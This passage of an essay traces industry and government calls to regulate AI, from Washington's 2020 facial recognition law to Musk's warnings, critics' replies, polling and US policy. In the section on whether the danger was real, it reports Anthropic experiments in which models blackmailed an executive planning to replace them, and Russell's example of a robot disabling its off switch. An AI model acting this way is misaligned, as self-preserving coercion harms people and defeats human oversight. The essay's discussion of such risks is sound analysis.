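The legislature of Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, passed a facial recognition law on 12 March 2020. The vote was 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, Smith thanked two legislators in particular and acknowledged that one of them, Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. Governor Jay Inslee signed the law on 31 March, and Smith called it the first in any state or nation devoted to permitting the technology while regulating its risks.

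It covers state and local agencies only, so the shops in Smith's proposal escaped. A separate privacy bill that would have regulated companies' use of the technology failed in the same session. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Subject | What Smith asked for in December 2018 | What the 2020 law required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies let outsiders test their product and publish the results | An agency may use a product only if its maker allows independent tests of accuracy and bias |
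| Openness | Companies explain what the product can and cannot do | The agency announces its plans, reports on error rates and effects on privacy, and consults the public |
| Human review | Anyone using it for decisions with serious consequences | Agencies using it for decisions with legal or similar effects |
| Notice to customers | A clear sign, after which entering counts as consent | Nothing |
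| Tracking by police | A court order, or an emergency | A warrant, a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one, or an emergency |

The human-review duty in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.030 Meaningful human review* (2020) covers decisions including those about loans, housing, insurance, jobs, health care and criminal justice. An example with invented numbers shows why the duty matters. Suppose a benefits office uses software to check 10,000 applicants for false identities. Ten applicants are using one, and the software catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 innocent people. If a clerk checks documents before refusing anyone, those people are only delayed, but without that check they lose their benefits.

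If independent testers find error rates above 1%, the law requires the agency to explain how it will deal with them but lets it keep using the product.

Washington's law did meet part of the ACLU's complaint about general surveillance. It restricts both following a person and identifying people in real time, and the second restriction should cover scanning a crowd. It also forbids the police to record people exercising their right to free speech or to choose targets by religion, race or political views, and requires them to tell criminal defendants before trial that they used the technology. But a detective does not normally need a warrant to compare a photograph from a shop's camera with a police database. Detroit police had used the technology in roughly this way before they arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020. Washington's law forbids the police to treat a match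 as their only grounds for an arrest, which would have helped Williams if the officers had obeyed it.

The law also had a gap for existing contracts. It took effect on 1 July 2021, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Washington State Enacts Groundbreaking Facial Recognition Law* (2020), and an agency with a contract by then did not have to write the accountability report until it renewed or extended the contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that agencies had more than a year to sign contracts and so delay the report. It thought this was probably one reason civil liberties groups had urged legislators to ban the technology, at least temporarily.

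The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* (2020) also exempts the Department of Licensing's work on drivers' licences, even though the ACLU had complained in 2018 that the department's face systems had helped federal officials find immigrants to deport. Inside Privacy's *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law* reported that Inslee vetoed a task force that would have studied abuses and accuracy, on the grounds that the budget did not pay for it. The veto left the law Smith praised without the body of experts that had been his first request in 2018.

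Still, Smith's campaign produced a binding law within two years of his first post, which neither Musk nor Altman achieved. The law was modest and applied in only one state, and a large local company supported its sponsors. Police were also easy to regulate, because departments are easy to locate, legislators control their budgets, and officers already work under warrants.

### The limits of June 2020

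During the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020, three companies restricted their sales of facial recognition. On 8 June Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, and asked for a national discussion about whether the police should use the technology. On 10 June Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition product for a year to give Congress time to write rules, and in 2021 it made the suspension indefinite. On 11 June Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

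Microsoft was refusing to sell facial recognition to police in Washington State only ten weeks after Smith praised the state's safeguards. He could say that he had always wanted a national law, but the refusal suggests that the state law was not enough to reassure the company, or at least its critics.

The companies made these promises within four days, faster than Congress could have acted. But the promises were incomplete, for the reason Smith had given in 2018. Clearview AI, which had built a database from billions of photographs on the internet, and established suppliers such as NEC kept selling to the police. The promises were also narrower than they sounded. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system with facial recognition for the British government, and said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not general-purpose. A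 company can interpret its own promise in this way, but a court would decide what Washington's warrant rule means.

### IBM and Google in January 2020

Five months earlier, IBM and Google had made broader requests as the European Commission prepared its first major proposals on AI. A leaked draft had raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years. In Brussels on 20 January 2020, Sundar Pichai of Google was open to a temporary ban and wanted governments to address the matter early. Smith of Microsoft preferred "a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver". Pichai probably found a ban easier to accept because Google, unlike Microsoft, was not selling general facial recognition to customers at the time.

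In his *Financial Times* article, published the same day, Pichai wrote that AI was too important not to regulate and that companies could not simply build a technology and let the market decide how people used it. He asked governments to weigh possible harms against social benefits, focus on high-risk uses, and keep European and American rules compatible. He also wanted them to build on existing rules. In his view, Europe's data protection law could serve as a foundation, medical device rules would suit an AI heart monitor, and only newer products such as self-driving cars needed new rules.

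Pichai's article was sensible, but it contained hardly any duties for companies. He said good rules should consider safety, fairness, accountability and the ability to explain decisions, but he didn't say what a company would have to do or what would happen if it failed to do it.

IBM's policy staff published more specific proposals the next day in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. The company proposed that firms appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI, assess the risk of each use, tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain decisions, and test for bias. It divided these duties between a system's provider and its owner. For example, if a bank buys software that scores loan applications, the software company should answer for how it trained the system and the bank for whom it has rejected, because each has that information.

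IBM wanted governments to avoid treating all AI alike and to rely on existing standards bodies to develop tests. It also suggested that companies meeting recognised standards might get some protection from liability. That would encourage companies to adopt the standards, but industry would help to write them, and if one turned out to be too weak, an injured person could have nobody to sue.

Both requests relied on the assumption that a system's purpose is known, since that is needed to decide whether the system is high-risk. A heart monitor and a loan-scoring program each have one purpose, but the assumption failed within the year. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which had no single purpose, and European officials later argued over how to classify it for that reason.

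### Microsoft and Google since 2023

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, changed its position after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its blueprint *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, still left most products to existing regulators. Microsoft also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls electricity grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, so that people could always stop it. But for "highly capable" models, it wanted a new agency to issue licences.

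A company that wanted a licence would have to notify the government before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, and let internal and outside experts test the model before release. The data centres that ran the models would need licences too. This plan is much closer to Altman's agency of 2015 and Musk's regulator of 2017 than to Smith's posts on facial recognition. Notice before training would also have given officials the insight Musk wanted, while they could still act on it. Microsoft left the definition of a highly capable model to be worked out, so the old problem of where to draw the line remained. Because Microsoft was one of the few companies with data centres large enough to run such models, its rivals had reason to be suspicious of the proposal.

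In May 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important not to regulate well". In June the company told the US Commerce Department that it opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the agencies that already supervised banks, hospitals and other industries. IBM took a similar view. At the hearing where Altman called for licences, it urged senators to regulate uses of AI.

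The hub-and-spoke system leaves decisions to officials who understand the industry. A medical regulator, for example, is a better judge of a diagnostic tool than a general AI agency would be. But no industry regulator is responsible for a model while its developer is still training it.

By 2025 both companies were more worried about too many rules than too few. That March, Google asked the White House for national legislation to override state laws on advanced AI, and argued that developers often cannot see how customers use their models. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were pressing the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. A single national standard is a reasonable goal, but a ten-year halt without one would have ruled out laws like Washington's, which Smith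 had offered as a model.

Microsoft and Google now accept duties on developers in Europe. In the summer of 2025 they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Google warned that the rules might slow European development. Under the code, companies with the most powerful models promise to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the legal duties behind the code in August 2026. These rules still require much less than Microsoft's licence would, because a company does not have to wait for permission.

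Google's and Microsoft's positions on weapons have diverged. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the founders' letter to the United Nations, announced the new principles with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In March 2026 Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, and Smith had said in 2018 that such private decisions were an inadequate substitute for law.

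## How researchers, rival executives, the press and the public judged the calls

Smith's critics mostly disputed details, such as whether a sign at a shop door amounts to consent. Musk's critics thought his warning was baseless, or at least decades early. Altman's 2015 posts attracted much less criticism, probably because fewer people read them, so the public argument in these years was mainly about Musk.

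### Whether the danger was real

Musk's dispute with Facebook began in private. On 19 November 2014, less than a month after Musk's remarks at MIT, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner in Palo Alto with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives, who tried to change his mind. Musk told them he genuinely believed AI was dangerous (Metz 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*).

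The disagreement became public nine days after Musk addressed the governors in July 2017. Asked about the call for proactive regulation during a live video, Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", called it "pretty irresponsible", and added that people should not ask for a slowdown, TechCentral reported. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about the benefits of AI and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won a prize. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, interpreted this as a response to Musk's remark.

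Zuckerberg backed the insult with a serious argument that self-driving cars and medical AI could save many lives, so people would die if they were delayed. Musk reasoned the same way about his own products. Metz reported that on a Tesla earnings call in 2018, Musk scolded journalists for ignoring the deaths that autonomous driving could prevent. This is a good argument against stopping all AI but a weak one against pausing only systems that might escape human control, and Musk had never said clearly whether he meant all AI or only those systems.

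Many researchers thought Musk did not realise how primitive AI was. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted "sigh" in response to Musk's speech, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Two days after the speech, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, said that people who gave such warnings did not work in AI, whereas he knew how hard it was to make anything work as a product. He suggested regulating the self-driving system on Musk's Teslas instead, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

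Brooks was wrong about who was worried. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had already listed researchers who took the danger seriously, including David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. In the 2016 survey by Grace and her co-authors, some respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. According to Slate Star Codex, 11% thought it described no real problem, 19% an unimportant one, and 70% one that was at least moderately important. So Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, was exaggerating when he told a conference in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But most respondents also thought that working on the problem then was less valuable than working on other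 problems in the field, which was closer to Etzioni's view than to Musk's.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and had been at the dinner, wrote in a Facebook post in early 2016 that a machine could take over the world only if its engineers made many stupid mistakes at once, as if they had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no off switch. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine, and that people feared one that did harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals evolved the urge to dominate because it helped them survive, and that AI, which did not evolve, has no such urge.

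*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a copy of the online argument that followed, includes Russell's answer. He imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. To use invented numbers, if the reward is 1 and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 0.99. If it can disable the person first without a penalty, its expected reward rises to 1, so it does, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

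LeCun replied that this would matter only in a world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards", as quoted by Parlons Futur. In the example, a penalty above 0.01 for harming the person does make the robot leave them alone. But the designers would also need penalties for locking the door, hiding the switch, lying about the coffee and anything else with the same effect. LeCun expected engineers to find and fix such gaps as they do in other machines, but Russell thought a very capable machine might find one before they did.

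Later tests have given Russell some support. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which it placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. In one, a model handling a company's email read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and other companies' models often did the same. Anthropic had not told the models to protect themselves, but it had deliberately left them few other options, and they had been trained on human writing, which is full of people protecting themselves. The result therefore does not prove that Russell's mechanism was at work. It does make the scenario LeCun called a fantasy seem less far-fetched, since these models came from companies that had tried to add safeguards.

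Other critics accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought it too distant to matter. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that he had surveyed 300 leading researchers and most expected machines as smart as people to take at least 50 more years. In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

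In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out that Russell had chosen that answer himself and was still worried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

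Forecasts of slow progress in AI have held up poorly. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed a machine that could beat a professional at Go, two weeks after LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. In July 2025, eight years after Brooks and his fellow speakers suggested that AI was at a very early stage, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. When Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060.

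Zuckerberg changed his position the most. In July 2025 he announced that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would build it, and that it would raise new safety concerns. Brooks has hardly changed his view. He says in *The Myth Buster*, a *Newsweek* interview, that language models "don't know what's true" and that change will come more slowly than people think. His caution has proved more accurate for robots, his own field, than for software.

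### Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms

Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the field's main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate with far-fetched scenarios, according to Futurism. Martin Ford, who had written a book about automation, told Scharping that fear of a machine takeover distracted people from the loss of millions of jobs, threats to privacy and cybercrime. The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, added predictive policing and surveillance to the list of neglected problems. The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014 but saw no grounds for fearing an apocalypse. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* quotes his view that nothing in the literature suggested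 AI could fully model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal".

That is probably still true, but it was a poor way to predict danger, because a system can write software or deceive a person without being able to do everything a mouse can.

Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed with him that governments should start regulating AI immediately. He wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today", meaning biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and companies that collect people's medical data. This shows that people didn't have to choose between Musk's worries and Walsh's. If Musk's warning made legislators more willing to act on AI, it might have helped Walsh's causes.

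The claim that extinction took up too much attention can be compared with newspaper coverage. J. Scott Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

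Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a large share for one person, which supports Kambhampati's complaint about the megaphone. But that figure includes articles about Tesla and articles that mocked him, so fewer than 12% can have covered his call for regulation. News about products took up far more space. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter and undercut the role of public action. Product news was therefore a bigger obstacle to coverage of bias than Musk was. Left-leaning outlets gave more prominence to discrimination and ethics, and right-leaning ones to economics and geopolitics.

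Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms throughout. The experiments measured ordinary readers' reactions just after seeing a headline, not how legislatures spend their time. The European Union did, however, address both concerns in one law, the AI Act, which has duties for hiring software and separate duties for the developers of the most powerful models.

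### Whether there was anything to regulate yet

In July 2017 Etzioni told Scharping that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". By September he had proposed his own rules in a *New York Times* article that The Community Voice reprinted as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He thought governments should regulate the tangible effects of AI, such as the safety of self-driving cars, because the field itself was too "amorphous" and changed too fast to define. He also thought that slowing the whole field would let China overtake the United States.

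Etzioni proposed that an AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, and that "My A.I. did it" should never excuse a crime. He also said a system should have to disclose that it is not human, and should not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

The rule on responsibility has held up well, largely because courts could reach the same result under ordinary law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Legislators have adopted versions of the disclosure rule. California passed one in 2018 for bots that try to sell things or influence votes, and the EU's AI Act has a broader one.

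Etzioni's confidentiality rule has fared worst. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a letter that the *New York Times* did not print, that AI would have to know all about people, and about those they deal with, to be of much use to them. Anyone who asks a chatbot how to comfort a friend with cancer gives it confidential information, and the rule does not make clear whether the user or the friend is the "source" who must approve.

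All three of Etzioni's rules apply to what a system does in use, and courts would mostly enforce them afterwards. He seems to have seen that this was not quite enough, because he also wrote that any AI must have an "impregnable 'off switch'". An off switch is part of the design, and officials cannot find out whether it is impregnable by waiting to see what happens. Somebody would have to inspect the system before it is used, as Musk wanted.

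After Oren Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni published an essay on whether to regulate AI, *Eyes on AI* in Issues in Science and Technology carried a reply agreeing that fear of extinction did not justify regulating all development. The reply said governments would still have to monitor scientific discoveries and decide which innovations needed rules. This monitoring is close to the insight Musk had asked for as a first step.

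The critics were right that nobody in 2017 could have written a good rule for dangerous models. The EU now presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Tianhe-2 supercomputer would have needed

10^25 ÷ (3.4 × 10^16 operations a second) ≈ 2.9 × 10^8 seconds,

or more than nine years of continuous work. A legislator of that time had no reason to choose such a number, and researchers only began to measure carefully how language models improve with more computing power around 2020. The threshold is still crude, but officials who had been recording the size of training runs since 2017 would at least have seen the trend early.

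### Musk's motives and regulatory capture

Some critics thought Musk was advertising himself. In *Vanity Fair*, Maureen Dowd reported the view that he cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand", according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, called him "a great promoter of Elon Musk" and noted that he was an engineer, not a computer scientist (ITIF, 2018). Musk had told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI, a claim that supported his warning but also flattered him. David Ha, a researcher at Google, replied that he had such access too and was "not impressed at all".

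Musk also stood to gain from some of the fears he raised. At a conference in January 2017 he said that people could live alongside superintelligence if they connected their brains to machines, and a few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company that would build such connections. He told LeCun over dinner that AI was dangerous, then phoned him a few weeks later to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

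Musk's lobbying for direct car sales at the July 2017 governors' meeting also bears on his motives. John Bel Edwards, the governor of Louisiana, had recently signed a law that Tesla said prevented it from selling cars there, and Tesla asked for a private meeting. The meeting was short, and Edwards told Musk to work out a compromise with the state's car dealers, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. Musk also raised direct sales with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut, but did not mention the subject in his public remarks.

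Asking for more regulation of AI on stage is consistent with asking for less regulation of one's own company in private, though it looks bad. Laws that make carmakers sell through dealers, for example, protect dealers from competition far more than they protect drivers from harm. This is a fairly clear case of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally has this result, because a firm gains a lot from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

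In AI, the usual suspicion is that large companies favour regulation because they can afford it more easily than smaller rivals can. Suppose a licence to develop advanced AI costs a company $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That is less than 0.02% of the roughly $111 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2017, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not pay it. A large company might therefore welcome the licence even if it made nobody safer.

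This explanation does not fit Musk in 2017 very well. Google led the field and OpenAI was a small non-profit, so an expensive licence would have protected the company he most wanted to restrain. Self-interest would have given him a better reason to support a power to pause development, since a pause gives those behind time to catch up. This motive is plausible because he had agreed with Altman in 2015 that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first, but a person who sincerely distrusted Google would have wanted the same thing.

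Research on capture in AI policy has mostly looked at the years after ChatGPT. Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or companies' influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals.

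Seventeen interviews with experts can show what informed people suspect, but not how often companies changed rules. The answers suggest that the more common danger is companies pushing for weaker regulation, the opposite of what Musk and Altman were asking for. OpenAI's 2022 paper to the European Union, which argued for lighter duties on general-purpose models, fits the experts' fears better than Altman's 2015 posts do.

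There are good reasons to think the early calls were sincere. Musk made the same argument at a private dinner, according to LeCun, who disagreed with him. Musk also gave $10 million for research he did not control, and later asked for the rules to cover Tesla too. Altman published his proposal before he had an AI company to protect. His near-silence on the subject after OpenAI began selling its models is better evidence of self-interest than anything he wrote in 2015.

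The critics had interests too, since LeCun worked for Facebook and two of the speakers who dismissed Musk's warning at MIT worked for Toyota and Amazon. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggested ways to reduce such doubts among researchers. That comparison is unfair to Musk's critics in 2017, who were rejecting arguments about machines that did not exist, whereas somebody who denies climate change has to explain away measurements.

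### What the public wanted

Most Americans already supported regulating AI when Musk spoke to the governors. In April 2017 the polling company Morning Consult published a survey of 2,200 Americans with 39 questions on AI, in which 71% supported national regulation and 67% supported international regulation (Scherer, 2017, *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*). National rules were strongly favoured by 37% and strongly opposed by 4%.

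Respondents admitted that they knew little about AI, however, and it is easy to support "regulation" in a poll. They could have meant anything from labels on chatbots to the power to halt development that Musk called for. In October 2017 the same company ran a poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that generally prefers light regulation, and respondents again saw a role for government, whichever industry was using the AI.

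Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe commissioned a survey on AI in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The pollsters interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 to match the American population in gender, age, race, education and other characteristics, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Of these, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

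Zhang and Dafoe reused a question from a 2017 European survey that asked whether robots and AI "require careful management". To test whether the wording mattered, they randomly assigned people to a statement about AI, robots or both, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Overall, 82% agreed, close to the European result. Few people would probably favour careless management, so this result is less informative than it seems.

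In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about 13 challenges that AI might create, and respondents considered all of them important for companies and governments to manage. They gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy, a list much closer to Walsh's than to Musk's. Still, when asked about machines that could do nearly all economically valuable work better than people, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction.

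Respondents who wanted AI managed had limited confidence in anyone who might do it. Among possible developers, university researchers ranked first, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them, followed by the US military at 49%. Facebook ranked last, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it at all, so Zuckerberg was poorly placed to reassure the public.

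More recent polling suggests that support for regulation did not fade as people became familiar with AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67% of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times, and majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

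## How governments responded between 2014 and 2022

In September 2018 Musk told Joe Rogan that trying to get people to slow AI down and regulate it had been "futile". In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk repeats Rogan's remark that "nobody listened", but a little later he says President Obama had "certainly listened". Musk also said he had met with Congress and warned "all 50 governors", though closer to thirty governors heard him in Providence.

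Musk suggested that these people did not quite understand the danger, did not think it was near, or did not know what to do about it. Governments acted as they did mostly because they doubted that the danger was near. Officials in Washington referred to his warning in public, but nearly every expert they consulted thought superhuman machines were decades away.

### Obama's White House

Only Musk's side of the Obama meeting seems to be public. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, quoted him as saying that he used his only one-on-one meeting with the president to encourage AI regulation rather than promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman noted that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015 but did not say whether this was the meeting. The date would fit Musk's claim that he appealed to Obama before he read Altman's first post, which appeared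 on 25 February. Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that Obama understood the point but was not going to do anything about it.

The White House took up AI in May 2016. It formed a subcommittee of federal departments to follow the technology, helped run five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for public comments. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016.

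No public document seems to connect this work with Musk's meeting, but the council's officials had heard the argument. They described a future in which machines escape human control and people could become extinct, and noted, without naming anyone, that "some influential industry leaders" had recently highlighted such fears. They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI, their term for AGI, "should have little impact on current policy".

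The council's main reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. If that is true, officials don't need to know how likely the danger is. This is plausible for the measures the council had in mind, such as making today's software more secure and paying for research, because they are useful either way. But the argument works only for policies that impose little burden, which excludes what Altman had asked for. Requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement could delay a project by months, which is a waste if the danger is imaginary but might provide the only warning if it is real.

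The council was also more confident about timing than its own evidence allowed. Its covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, which meant by 2036. But it also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points gives, for 2036,

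10% + 40% × (14 ÷ 18) ≈ 41%.

The officials had reasons to discount the survey, since it leaned towards enthusiasts and the field had a record of excessive optimism. They recalled that Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Even so, "very unlikely" is a strong phrase for something the surveyed experts gave about a two in five chance.

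The council said that if a risk fell under an agency's existing rules, officials should first ask whether those rules were adequate, and adapt them if not. The people who sent comments generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. They were not a representative sample of the public, and in a poll six months later most people supported national regulation. The council accepted one of Calo's complaints, that agencies lacked technical expertise, and asked them to employ their own senior experts.

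The council came closest to Musk's position on monitoring. It recommended that its subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on AI progress, that the government watch AI in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed, including about whether they expected to reach a major milestone soon. This monitoring was roughly what Musk called insight. It was federal policy, at least on paper, nine months before he told the governors that the government had no insight.

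Musk was still mostly right in practice, because companies did not have to tell officials anything. The council itself noted that companies were regularly publishing their basic research and that monitoring would become harder if competition made them secretive.

The council's milestones were fairly well chosen. Researchers had told it to watch for systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, for a single method that replaces several, and for transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. As an example of transfer, the council described a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to write Russian poetry. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate and write verse without special training in either. That progress would have been a good reason to alert the president, but no public report on the milestones seems to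 have followed. Obama had left office three months after the council published its recommendations.

Obama gave his own opinion in an interview with *WIRED*, which the magazine also published on 12 October, according to MIT News. The editor, Scott Dadich, asked him about Musk and Bostrom, in an exchange that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reproduced. Obama said he had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile groups using AI to break into systems, and gave the example of an algorithm designed only to obtain nuclear codes and launch missiles.

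Joi Ito, who ran the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that general AI would need one or two dozen more breakthroughs and that people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out "right when you see it about to happen".

Obama's joke about the power cord describes something like Musk's regulator, with both insight into AI development and the power to halt it. In 2016, no official was in a position to shut down any AI company's systems. Obama also assumed that people would see the danger coming, but in Bostrom's treacherous turn they would not.

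### The Trump administration's guidance to agencies

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. He told agencies to prioritize AI research, open more government data to researchers and train workers. He also gave the White House budget office 180 days to issue guidance on how agencies should regulate AI, including how they could reduce barriers to its use.

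The budget office published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum that November, 15 months late. The memorandum listed ten principles, including public participation, fairness, transparency and safety, and told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of any rule. Agencies had to avoid measures that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and were warned against precaution that held AI to an impossibly high standard. Musk had requested nearly the reverse, a regulator that would hold up a company until it was convinced that the company's system was safe.

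The budget office limited the memorandum to "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. It excluded machines that match or exceed people across many fields, or improve their own abilities, as "more theoretical". That was reasonable for an instruction to the agencies that supervise banks, drugs and cars, but it meant that the one government-wide document on regulating AI left out the systems Musk and Altman had asked officials to regulate.

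A November 2020 memorandum required each federal agency to publish a plan by May 2021 listing its legal powers over AI and the information it already collected from companies. These plans could have given the government some insight into AI. In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported that about 88% of the agencies they had examined had not published one. The change of president two months after the memorandum probably explains part of this, though President Biden never withdrew it. Officials who could not finish an inventory of their existing powers were not ready to run anything like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI.

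### Congress and OpenAI's testimony

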